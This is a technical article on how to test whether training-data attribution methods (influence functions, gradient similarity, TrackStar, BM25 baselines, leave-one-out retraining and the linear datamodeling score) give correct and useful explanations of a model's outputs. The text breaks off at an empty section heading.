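# Measuring whether training-example explanations are correct and useful

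## What a training-example explanation claims

A training-example explanation accounts for a model's output by identifying examples in the data the model learned from. It is usually a short ranked list, sometimes with a number beside each example. Researchers call the field training data attribution. Engineers use its methods to find mislabelled or poisoned data, trace a factual statement to where the model may have learned it, and debug unintended behaviour. Other explanation techniques identify words in the prompt or components inside the network.

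Testing such a list, or choosing between two methods that return different lists, requires knowing what the list is supposed to mean. Developers of these methods have meant quite different things by it, and a test that is appropriate for one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

### One explanation up close

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on C4, a corpus of 365 million passages of English web text. Given the prompt "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of:", the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. They then used their attribution method, TrackStar, to score every passage in the corpus for its influence on that answer. The top-ranked passage was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia.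 The second was a one-line comment under a post about Alemayehu Eshete's song "Addis Ababa Bete", praising the song and expressing thanks for the post.

Neither passage mentions Alemayehu Shumye, so they give the reader no evidence of where he died. But Chang and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the model may have no information about the person and may fall back on statistical associations between names and nationalities. If so, a correct explanation should show passages like these two, which put an Alemayehu close to Ethiopia or Addis Ababa. It is also possible that TrackStar got this one wrong, and reading the passages isn't enough to tell whether it did.

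Other lists from the same method look better or worse. For a query about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam, which makes the answer a sensible guess without stating it. For a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and games, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise.

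### From an answer to a number

The query is the input and output being explained. Before a method can attribute the query to training examples, someone has to choose a number, the readout, to measure on the model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls the function that computes this number the model output function. It takes the query and the model's parameters and returns one real number. *TRAK* defines an attribution method as a function that takes the query and the n training examples and returns an attribution score for each example. The explanation shows a person the few training examples with the highest scores.

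If p is the probability that the model gives the answer, common readouts are the loss, −log p, and the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Some researchers use the raw logit instead, which is the score the network assigns to a word before it converts scores into probabilities. Chang and colleagues tried all three inside one version of their method and found little difference in the rankings. The choice matters more when an evaluator averages over queries. Suppose that deleting some passage takes one answer from p = 0.9 to 0.5, and that deleting another passage takes a different answer from 0.99 to 0.9. Measured by loss, the changes are 0.59 and 0.10, so the average mostly reflects the uncertain answer. Measured by log-odds they are 2.2 and 2.4, about equal. (Within a single query, loss and log-odds rank deletions identically, because each depends only on p and moves in one direction with it.)

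The query also has to specify whether to explain the model's answer or the dataset's. When asked which country Victoria Park is in, the model answered "United Kingdom", but the dataset's answer was "Australia". The top passage TrackStar retrieved for the model's answer describes the Victoria Park in London, so the answer was defensible. Passages retrieved for "Australia" would have explained the dataset's answer instead. Of 1,592 queries that the model got wrong by the dataset's standard, 28.5% had a retrieved passage that stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were correct alternatives.

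### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to score a training example is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the readouts. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, group this method with others that retrain on altered data, and contrast them with estimators that use gradients. Retraining once per example is infeasible for a large model, so most methods in use avoid it.

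Influence functions come from robust statistics. Imagine giving a training example z slightly more weight during training. The best setting of the parameters then shifts in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a vector that records how this loss responds to a small nudge in each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total training loss curves around its minimum. Multiplying by the gradient for the query q turns the shift in parameters into a change in the query's loss:

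influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Deleting z amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so multiplying this number by −1/n estimates how much the query's loss would change without z. An example with negative influence is helpful, because giving it more weight lowers the loss. Park and colleagues print the same product without the minus sign, so mixing the two conventions reverses the ranking. The derivation assumes that training has reached the unique minimum of a convex loss. Deep networks don't satisfy this assumption, so practitioners replace H with an approximation (the Gauss-Newton matrix) and add a small constant along its diagonal to keep it invertible. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews these changes and the known discrepancies between the resulting estimates and real retraining.

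Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and keeps the dot product ∇L(q)·∇L(z). One small training step on z lowers the query's loss roughly in proportion to this dot product, which justifies using it alone. But long passages tend to have large gradients, so they come up for unrelated queries. Many methods therefore divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradient vectors, which gives the cosine. In the C4 experiments, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252. Mean reciprocal rank is the average over queries of one divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so a query whose first such passage is in fourth place scores 0.25. TrackStar reached 0.338. It uses both the cosine and an approximate Hessian, so it falls somewhere between the two families.

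Some methods follow the training run. TracIn, the best known, computes the gradient dot product at several saved checkpoints θₜ and adds the results, weighting each by the learning rate ηₜ:

Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q; θₜ)·∇L(z; θₜ)

Earlier checkpoints are useful because a model may learn a common fact early, after which the gradients for that fact shrink and the final checkpoint holds little trace of where it came from. Chang and colleagues used only the final checkpoint and suspect this happened with the Munich Symphony Orchestra, for which the top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra in Amsterdam. A TracIn score describes what training steps on z contributed during a particular run. That can differ from the effect of removing z, since other examples might have compensated for its absence.

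Another family of methods compares representations. These methods pass the query q and each training example z through an encoder r, then rank the examples by the similarity of the internal vectors, sim(r(q), r(z)), usually the cosine. The encoder can be the model being explained or a separate one. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, includes a baseline that uses a separate encoder, CLIP, which is a general-purpose model of images and text. The baseline scores a group of training images by their average CLIP similarity to the generated image. *GUDA* notes that such similarity does not account for the effect of removing data. The baseline was still competitive on some of the paper's ranking measures, but it was typically weaker at identifying the single most important group.

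BM25 is a standard text-search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. It uses nothing from the model, so it returns the same list for the same text even if the model is retrained from different starting weights or replaced with one that never saw the corpus. Its list therefore cannot be evidence of how a particular model reached its answer, which makes BM25 a good baseline for other methods.

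### What somebody could mean by the list

A person who offers the Addis Ababa list could mean that the model would have answered differently without these passages. This is a causal claim, and an evaluator can test it directly only by changing the training data. The person could also mean that the model treats the passages as similar to the query. This is a claim about the model's internal geometry, which the evaluator can check without retraining anything. Or the person could mean that the passages will help somebody decide something, such as whether to trust the answer. To test that, the evaluator needs a decision and people (or a program) to make it.

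Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and what produced the model's output. It applies most naturally to the causal claim. For the similarity claim, faithfulness requires only that the scores match the model's own representations, even if those similarities played no part in producing the answer. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves the decision or task. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. It isn't part of any of the three claims, but it is easy to observe and easy to mistake for evidence of faithfulness or usefulness.

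An explanation of a generated image can look plausible without being correct. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows the training images that several methods ranked highest for the same generated pictures. For a skateboarding picture, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including encoders that measure visual similarity without using the generator. Those encoders did relatively poorly when the test measured the effect of removing the selected images. For a generated car, D-TRAK returned some boats, aircraft and a dog, while the other methods mostly returned cars. Looking at the dog can't show whether training on it affected the generated car, though most viewers would rate D-TRAK lower for including it.

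Chang and colleagues found the same split in text. BM25 was far better at finding passages that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 against TrackStar's 0.338. To measure effect on the model, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the answer. BM25's passages raised that probability by 0.83% on average, and TrackStar's raised it by 2.11%. In a parallel experiment on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labeled as stating the fact had less effect on the model than those TrackStar retrieved (0.52% against 0.90%).

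This test probably favours gradient methods, because the effect of one gradient step is close to what their formulas approximate, though one such method, the plain dot product, scored only 0.04%. The test also measures only what a passage can still add at the end of training, which may be little if the model learned its content long ago. The result therefore supports the claim that passages that state a fact often differ from passages that change the model more firmly than it supports any claim about what the model would have lacked without them. The gap may also shrink, since TrackStar's picks included more fact-stating passages as the models grew and trained for longer.

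Usefulness is distinct from both. The London passage for Victoria Park helps a person checking the model's apparent error, whether or not removing it would have changed the answer. The comment about the song doesn't help confirm where Alemayehu Shumye died, but it could be the most informative item on the list for an engineer who wants to know whether the model recalls facts about obscure people or guesses from their names, provided the causal claim behind it is true. If that claim is false, the engineer comes away with a wrong theory of the model and a vivid example that seems to support it.

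### A method that disclaims causation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states what its training-example explanations claim, which most papers leave readers to infer. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, comes with a function that retrieves training text for any chunk of the model's output. The paper defines the result as the k training items that score highest on sim(r(x), r(D)), where r is the model's own encoder, x is the text in question and D is a training item. It says that it seeks similarity and does not claim influence, since that would require approximating retraining. It adds that the scores are meaningful only if they reflect the model's actual representation rather than an external metric.

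That claim can be checked against the implementation. The search index holds about 11 billion chunks of training text, and its vectors come from a different model, a fine-tuned version of the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Steerling-8B's own vectors have 4,096 dimensions and those in the index have 1,024, so Madsen and colleagues trained a small network that takes Steerling's vector for a chunk and predicts the vector the embedding model would give the same chunk. The user therefore sees training chunks that are close to the output's predicted vector in the embedding model's space, which are not necessarily the chunks closest to it in Steerling's own space. The two may well agree most of the time, since the network's predictions are based on Steerling's own states.

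The reported accuracy figure measures only the compression that makes searching the index feasible, not this step. When queried with 1,000 chunks drawn from the index itself, the search returned the query chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. To check the stated claim, one could run a sample of training chunks through Steerling-8B, rank them by similarity within the model, and compare that ranking with the one users get. This needs no retraining and would take fairly little compute.

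The paper's wording is also slightly inconsistent. When describing the feature in use, the paper first says that it identifies the most influential training examples, then calls it a scalable proxy for influence rather than "a faithful or causal account". Calling it a proxy still makes a modest claim about influence, which an evaluator could test by altering the training data. The paper defines an explanation as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention and training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Similarity scores don't predict such an effect, so the paper is right to say that the feature doesn't give a faithful account.

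### Several right answers to the causal question

Even the causal claim doesn't have a single correct answer for each training example, and a toy case with two examples shows why.

Suppose training examples A and B are duplicates, and the readout is 1 if the training set contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Deleting only A from the full training set leaves the readout at 1 because B is still there, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 0. The effect of B is 0 for the same reason. Deleting both lowers the readout from 1 to 0.

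A's effect can also be averaged over random training sets that keep each example with probability one half. When A is included, the readout is always 1. When A is left out, the readout is 1 only if B is included, which happens half the time. The average effect of A is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In general, it is 1 minus the probability of keeping B, so it drops to 0.1 when 90% of the data is kept. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, adds the examples in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the readout when it is added. A changes the readout by 1 if it is added before B, which happens in half of the orders, and by 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is also 0.5.

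| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What does deleting A alone cost? | 0 |
| What does deleting A and B together cost? | 1 |
| What does A add on average, keeping half the data? | 0.5 |
| What does A add on average, keeping 90% of the data? | 0.1 |
| What is A's Shapley value? | 0.5 |

With ten copies, deleting one still has an effect of 0, and deleting all ten has an effect of 1. The Shapley value of each copy is 0.1. The average effect with half the data is the chance that all nine other copies are missing, about 0.002. All these numbers are correct. A method that gives A a score of 0 has estimated the leave-one-out effect perfectly, but a user who relies on it to find out where the model learned the fact will look in the wrong place.

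The toy example also violates an assumption of most attribution methods. Park and colleagues point out that nearly all of them are additive, meaning that a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Here the scores should predict a readout of 1 for A alone, for B alone and for the pair, but if A and B each score 1, the prediction for the pair is 2. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples generally act as a group in practice, and that their joint effect is much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

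This kind of redundancy is normal in web text. Chang and colleagues counted the C4 passages that mention both of the things each of their facts connects, and found up to about a million for a single fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists redundancy among the causes of poor attribution performance in language models.

The correct explanation also depends on how the effect of removing training examples is measured. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much removing them raises the model's uncertainty about the query. If a deletion turned a confident right answer into an equally confident wrong one, the uncertainty would not change, so the deletion would score low on this measure even though it greatly reduced the probability of the right answer. The same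 deletion can also have different effects in training runs that differ only in their random choices, so an explanation has to specify whether it is about this particular model or about models trained with the same recipe.

Park and colleagues make a case for the field agreeing on one target. They hold that an attribution method is useful insofar as it predicts what would happen after training on a given subset of the data, and they propose to measure this with the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts over random subsets. The proposal is quantitative and doesn't depend on the task, which is a large improvement on judging examples by eye. But a person reading a list of three passages seldom wants to know what would happen after training on a random half of the corpus, and the duplicate example shows that the answer to that question can be far from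 the answer they need. Agreeing on a target would make methods comparable, but the target could still be wrong for a given use. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that tests on random subsets conflict with tests of finding known supporting passages, and that existing benchmarks can't show why because they differ in corpus, queries and task simultaneously.

### Setting up an evaluation

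An evaluator can avoid a good deal of this confusion by fixing five things in order, before looking at any scores.

1. The claim. Write down the sentence that the explanation is supposed to make true, such as "without these passages the model would be less likely to answer Addis Ababa". If the sentence concerns similarity or help with a decision, the evaluation needs a different kind of evidence and may need no retraining.

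2. The readout. For the Addis Ababa query it could be the log-odds of the two-word answer given the prompt. Specify whose answer it is, the model's or the dataset's.

3. The target, meaning the quantity that a perfect score would equal. For a causal claim this covers which examples go, alone or in groups, what share of the data remains, and whether the comparison is with one retrained model or the average of several.

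4. The baseline. Random examples are the minimum. BM25 or an outside encoder is more demanding, and more telling, because a method that can't beat a formula with no access to the model has given little reason to think that it describes the model.

5. The budget, in training runs, storage and candidate examples. Park and colleagues estimate their score with 100 to 500 retrained models, which is feasible for small networks and hopeless for an 8-billion-parameter one; the single extra training step in the C4 study was a concession to that. The pool of candidates needs the same care. When Chang and colleagues ran their version of TRAK with 300 distractor sentences per query, it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. Against all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, it reached 0.001.

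## Retraining without one example

An evaluator can't measure the leave-one-out effect of every passage in a large corpus, but can measure it for a few dozen and then check whether an attribution method gave high scores to the passages with large effects.

1. Fix the queries and the readout, and draw the training examples to remove at random. Do this before computing any attribution scores, so that the scores can't affect the choice.
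2. Train the model on the full data with several retraining seeds.
3. For each chosen example, train again without it, using the same seeds.
4. For each query, subtract the readout with the example from the readout without it, and average the difference over seeds.
5. Within each query, correlate these averages with the method's scores across the removed examples. Then average the correlations over queries.

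The average in step 4 estimates the expected leave-one-out effect, which is the mean change over all possible seeds. This effect describes the training procedure more than any single model. In step 5, Spearman correlation compares only the order of the examples, while Pearson correlation is also higher when the scores are proportional to the effects. Neither correlation falls if a method's predicted changes are all ten times too large.

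### From close agreement to near zero

Koh and Liang (2017) ran this comparison in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that brought influence functions into machine learning. They trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, picked one test image that the model got wrong, and computed the influence of the training images on its loss. They then took the 500 images with the largest scores in absolute value and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, even when they used a faster approximation instead of the exact inverse-Hessian calculation. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the theory ought to work in this case.

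They also tried a convolutional network, which doesn't satisfy the theory's assumptions. They tested only the 100 most influential images. For each one, they deleted the image and trained the finished network for another 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining deep networks and often found poor agreement. According to Bae, Ng and colleagues in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), they found that the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the query. Basu and colleagues called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous". Many researchers then turned to indirect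 tests, such as whether the scores pick out mislabelled examples.

Later replies give two explanations for why influence functions agree poorly with retraining. One is that removing a single example has too small an effect to see against the randomness of training. The other is that influence functions approximate something other than retraining from scratch, so agreement would be poor even without noise. An evaluator needs to know which explanation applies, because more training runs can average out the noise but won't make influence functions approximate retraining.

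### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose that removing a passage changes the readout by 0.001 on average, and that the readout varies between retraining seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, but deleting one example from a large dataset should have an effect much smaller than the spread between seeds. With n independent runs with the passage and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/n). The effect equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.0005, which requires n = 20,000. Even then, about half of such experiments would produce an estimate below two standard errors.

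Giving the run with the passage and the run without it the same starting weights and data order helps a great deal, because much of the variation is then common to both and cancels in the difference. If the paired readouts have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed falls to 20,000 × (1 − ρ), which is 200 when ρ is 0.99.

Ranking many examples is slightly less demanding than establishing each effect separately. The accuracy of the ranking depends on the noise in each average relative to the real differences between examples. The table assumes that the true effects of the removed examples have a standard deviation of 0.001. It gives the expected Pearson correlation between the measured effects and the scores of a perfect method, one whose scores equal the true effects.

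| Runs per removed example | Independent seeds | Same seeds for every removal (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.999 |

With one run each and independent seeds, a perfect method looks worthless. The correlation of 0.99 is only an assumption, and small differences between paired runs can grow during training, so it makes sense to measure the correlation in a pilot before fixing the budget. The evaluator can also undo the pairing by dropping an example from the dataset and letting the remaining ones move up, which changes the contents of every later batch.

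### Treating the effect as a random variable

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on a small scale. They treat both the leave-one-out effect and the attribution score as random variables, because both depend on weights that vary with the random seed. They trained image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each dataset they measured the effect of every training image on every test image, a total of 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs. Each measurement used the last five checkpoints from ten training runs with the image and ten without. They then used a t-test to compute a p-value for each pair, where a high value means that noise could easily account for the measured effect.

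When the starting weights varied, the p-value for the leave-one-out effect averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs. When only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Results were noisier for larger architectures. On the digits, with only the batches varying, adding a third layer to the two-layer network raised the average from 0.025 to 0.370, and the average for a vision transformer was 0.786.

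These p-values are rough. If removing an image never had any effect, a calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that this one isn't calibrated. The test computes its variance by comparing every checkpoint trained with the image against every checkpoint trained without it, which loses the benefit of shared starting weights and raises the p-values. It also treats all 2,500 comparisons as independent, which lowers them. The p-values are probably good enough for comparing one setting with another, but not for deciding how many individual effects are real.

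Gradient cosine scores were far more stable than the leave-one-out effect they were supposed to estimate. On the digits, their average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effect. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and it means an evaluator can't treat agreement between seeds as a sign of accuracy. For the two-layer network on the digits, even the mean scores from influence functions, gradient dot products and gradient cosine didn't correlate with the mean leave-one-out effect. They did correlate considerably with the change caused by one additional training step on the image, which is a small local adjustment to a finished model.

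Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating on low-noise pairs, meaning a training example and a query for which the effect is large relative to its variation across seeds. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. The advice is sound, since a method can't be expected to predict an effect that changes sign from one seed to the next. But finding the pairs takes the same repeated retraining that makes the test compute-intensive. Using the same runs to select pairs and score methods would also favour pairs that look strong by luck, so an evaluator should select with half of the seeds and test with the other half. The result applies only to those pairs. For an ordinary output that a user asks about, probably no single training example has a reliable effect, and the evaluation should report how often that happens.

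### Averaging over hundreds of seeds

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, are more optimistic about the leave-one-out test. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that the dataset determines. An attribution method should then predict how removing an example changes that distribution, rather than the outcome of one particular run. On this view, a low correlation with a few noisy runs is weak evidence against the method.

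The test used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. The attribution method, unrolled differentiation, follows the training run step by step to calculate how a slight change in an example's weight would have changed the final model. For individual retrained models, the correlation between predicted and measured outputs was close to zero. When the outputs were averaged over more seeds, the correlation between the means rose, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds. The full-data and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on pairing them.

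Part of the earlier failure may be due to too few training runs, since Nguyen and colleagues averaged over ten and the correlation in the concrete experiment needed hundreds. But the two experiments also differ in data, network and attribution method, so the comparison is only suggestive. Unrolled differentiation is usually more accurate than influence functions but takes much more computation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that it converges to influence functions (plus a component that the Hessian can't determine) if training settles into a local minimum and some further conditions hold. The two methods also gave similar predictions late in training on the concrete data. It is therefore plausible that influence functions would also do well against averages over enough seeds, at least for a network this small.

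Working with distributions also reveals effects that the mean misses. In a synthetic regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more between seeds. The second point better explains why a model behaves erratically, but a test based on mean effects would give a method little credit for finding it. Ranking by effect on variance instead of the mean can produce a completely different order. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random subsets of the training data, the two subsets with the largest effect on the mean overlapped with the two that most increased the variance 8% of the time on the concrete data and 11% on handwritten digits, compared with 10% for two random picks.

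### A leave-one-out test on a language model

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran the test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. LoRIF is a version of influence functions that saves storage by compressing each training example's gradient. They compared it with LoGRA, an earlier method that stores projected gradients without this compression.

They cut the training set to 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to make thousands of retraining runs feasible. They drew 50 of these sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out a different one of the drawn sequences, for 2,550 runs in total. Each run lasted three epochs with batches of eight, or 384 steps, so the whole experiment took just under a million training steps.

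Li and colleagues paired the models by giving all 51 within a seed the same starting weights, data order and batches. To train a model without a particular sequence, they removed that sequence from its batch, leaving seven there, and kept every other batch the same. They also turned off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) and made the computation deterministic.

Li and colleagues used 487 blocks of held-out text as queries and measured the loss on each. For each query, they ranked the 50 removals by their average effect on the loss over the 50 seeds. The mean Spearman correlation between these rankings and the attribution scores was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377).

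Both methods predict real leave-one-out effects in a language model, though far from perfectly, and LoRIF did slightly better on this set of removals. The intervals come from resampling the queries, but all 487 queries share the same 50 removed sequences. With a different 50, both correlations could change by more than the intervals allow for, and the 0.032 gap might disappear. Li and colleagues also averaged each method's scores over the 50 full-data models. Someone explaining a single deployed model has only that model's scores, which probably agree less well with the expected effect.

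It is also hard to say how good 0.397 is without knowing what a perfect method would have scored. The evaluator can roughly estimate that from the same runs by computing the effects separately from two halves of the seeds and checking how well the halves agree. If they barely agree, much of the shortfall comes from noise in the measured effects.

### Influence functions and the proximal Bregman response

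The other explanation for the breakdown concerns what influence functions compute. Bae and colleagues start from the result of retraining, change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate, and measure how much each change contributes to the difference between the two.

Influence functions estimate the effect of further training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch. For a convex problem with a unique minimum, this makes no difference. A large network has many settings that fit the data equally well, and the one it reaches depends on where training started, so the results can be far apart. Bae and colleagues call this difference the warm-start gap. The small constant added to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current weights, which produces the proximity gap. Most training also stops before it converges,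 so if one deletes an example and continues training, much of the change comes from the extra training. This creates the non-convergence gap. The remaining differences are approximation errors. Influence functions treat the response as linear when it is curved (linearisation error), and they invert the Hessian only approximately (solver error).

Bae and colleagues tested image classification, image reconstruction, regression, binary classification and language modelling. On every task, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement with retraining. For most of the networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The estimates were therefore fairly accurate for a quantity other than the effect of retraining, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

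To define it, write θˢ for the finished weights, z for the training example and N for the size of the training set. The PBRF gives, for each value of ε, the weights θ that minimise

D(θ, θˢ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² − ε L(z; θ)

D measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those of the finished model. It is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance derived from the loss function, and for squared-error loss it amounts to the squared difference between the predictions. The middle term penalises changes to the weights, and λ sets its strength. The last term rewards weights that raise the loss on z, and setting ε = 1/N corresponds to removing z from the training data. When ε is zero, the best weights are θˢ, even if training stopped early, so the result doesn't include the effect of extra training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*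 (2023) uses the same definition for large language models.

The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if someone pushed it to fit z less well while keeping its other predictions and its weights roughly where they are. A model with two weights shows how much this can differ from removing z before training. Training example A pulls w₁ toward 1, and example B pulls w₂ toward 1. Training starts from (0, 0) and ends at (1, 1). The query has the same input as A, so the model's prediction for it is w₁.

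- Retraining from scratch without A ends at (0, 1), and the prediction drops from 1 to 0.
- Continuing from (1, 1) without A changes nothing, because the model already fits B and has no reason to move.
- The influence estimate is 0, because the model fits A perfectly and the gradient of A's loss has vanished.
- The PBRF also leaves the weights at (1, 1).

A method could therefore match the PBRF exactly and give A a score of 0, even though the model learned the answer only from A. Unrolled differentiation would also give 0 if training ran to convergence, because A would eventually bring w₁ to 1 even at a hundredth of its normal weight. Only removing A entirely would reveal its effect. Large language models seldom fit a passage this perfectly, but Chang and colleagues suspected that gradients had shrunk for the Munich Symphony Orchestra, which would be a milder form of the same problem.

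So agreement with the PBRF doesn't make an explanation correct when the claim is that the model would have answered differently if it had never seen the passage. The warm-start gap is an error for that claim. Bae and colleagues have a better case when the question is about the finished model. Someone looking for mislabelled examples wants to know which ones are harming the current model, and the effects of a new random start or a longer training run would get in the way. Developers who change how influence functions approximate the Hessian can also check the result against the PBRF without the noise of retraining. But using the PBRF to compare families of methods would favour influence functions, because they are designed to approximate it and text search and representation similarity are not.

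### Using the test to rank methods

With too few seeds, every method scores near zero and the order among them is mostly luck. Since all the methods face the same noisy target, the luck is also shared across queries, and adding more queries won't necessarily remove it. A simple safeguard is to rank the methods separately on two halves of the seeds and see whether the same one wins. (Tests that retrain on random subsets have a noise problem of their own, along with a correction for it.)

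Testing only the top-ranked examples, as Koh and Liang did, can't reveal an influential example that the method scored near zero. It can also inflate the correlation. The largest scores in absolute value include strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples, and a method that merely separates these two groups will show a high Pearson correlation even if its order within each group is random. Removing examples at random can easily miss the influential ones, since each example has only about a 5% chance of being included when an evaluator removes 50 out of 1,024. A better test includes both a random sample and the top picks of every method under comparison, and reports the two sets separately.

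Continuing to train a finished model takes less compute than retraining, but it favours methods that estimate local changes, and in the two-weight example it misses the effect completely. If there is not enough compute for anything else, the evaluator should at least train a control copy on the full data for the same number of steps and measure the difference from that copy. The control accounts for the effect of extra training, but it doesn't show what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on the example.

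Redundancy is the hardest of these problems because more runs don't help. As with the duplicates A and B, removing any one copy of a repeated fact has an effect near zero, so a method that ranks the copies at the top scores worse than one that overlooks them. In a corpus where most facts have several sources, the leave-one-out correlation therefore depends largely on the minority of examples that are irreplaceable, and the method with the highest correlation may be a poor guide to where the model learned everything else.

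## Retraining on random subsets

Leaving out one training example usually changes a model too little to measure, and changes nothing when the example has a duplicate. Leaving out a random half of the training data has a much larger effect. An evaluator can retrain the model on many random halves and check whether the attribution scores predict which halves produce a model that is confident in its answer. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) of Park and colleagues measures this, and has become the standard way to compare attribution methods.

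### How the score works

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each holding the same share α of the examples. A typical choice is α = 0.5 and M = 100 or more.
2. Train R models on each subset with different retraining seeds, and average the readout over them for each query.
3. Compute the attribution scores for the full training set.
4. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples it contains. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
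5. For each query, compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M average readouts.
6. Average the correlations over queries.

Write sᵢ for the score of example i, Sⱼ for subset j, and f̄(Sⱼ) for the average readout after training on it. For one query,

LDS = Spearman correlation, over j = 1, …, M, between Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} sᵢ and f̄(Sⱼ)

Suppose there are four training examples, a method scores them 5, 2, 1 and −1, and each subset contains two of them. The readouts below are invented.

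| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The method puts two neighbouring pairs of subsets in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.89.

Like the leave-one-out correlations, the LDS doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the subsets are all the same size and every sum rises equally. A method could therefore mark every training example as helpful and get the same LDS as a method that correctly separates helpful examples from harmful ones. Users can't rely on a high LDS to know whether a passage raised or lowered the probability of the answer.

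The test needs M × R training runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets with 5 to 100 seeds each, or 500 to 10,000 runs, and averaged over as many as 2,000 queries. The runs don't depend on the attribution method, so an evaluator can reuse them for every method. *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, a documentation page for quanda, a toolkit of attribution benchmarks, recommends storing the subset models' outputs for this purpose. Adding another method to a comparison then requires only computing its scores.

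The name comes from datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's readout from the list of examples in its training set. In the linear version, each example has a fixed weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the examples present. Park and colleagues describe how to fit it. Train a model on each of m random subsets, then choose the weights β that minimise

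(1/m) Σⱼ (β · 1_{Sⱼ} − f(Sⱼ))² + μ‖β‖₁

Here 1_{Sⱼ} is a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples are in the subset, f(Sⱼ) is the readout, and the last term pushes the weights of unimportant examples to zero. The fitted weights are themselves attribution scores. They do well on the LDS because they are fitted to almost the same quantity that the LDS measures. But an accurate fit may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" for this reason, and they designed TRAK as a substitute that takes less compute. They report that TRAK can be as accurate as datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster on CIFAR-10 and on QNLI, a task in which a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

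### Why removing more data gives a clearer signal

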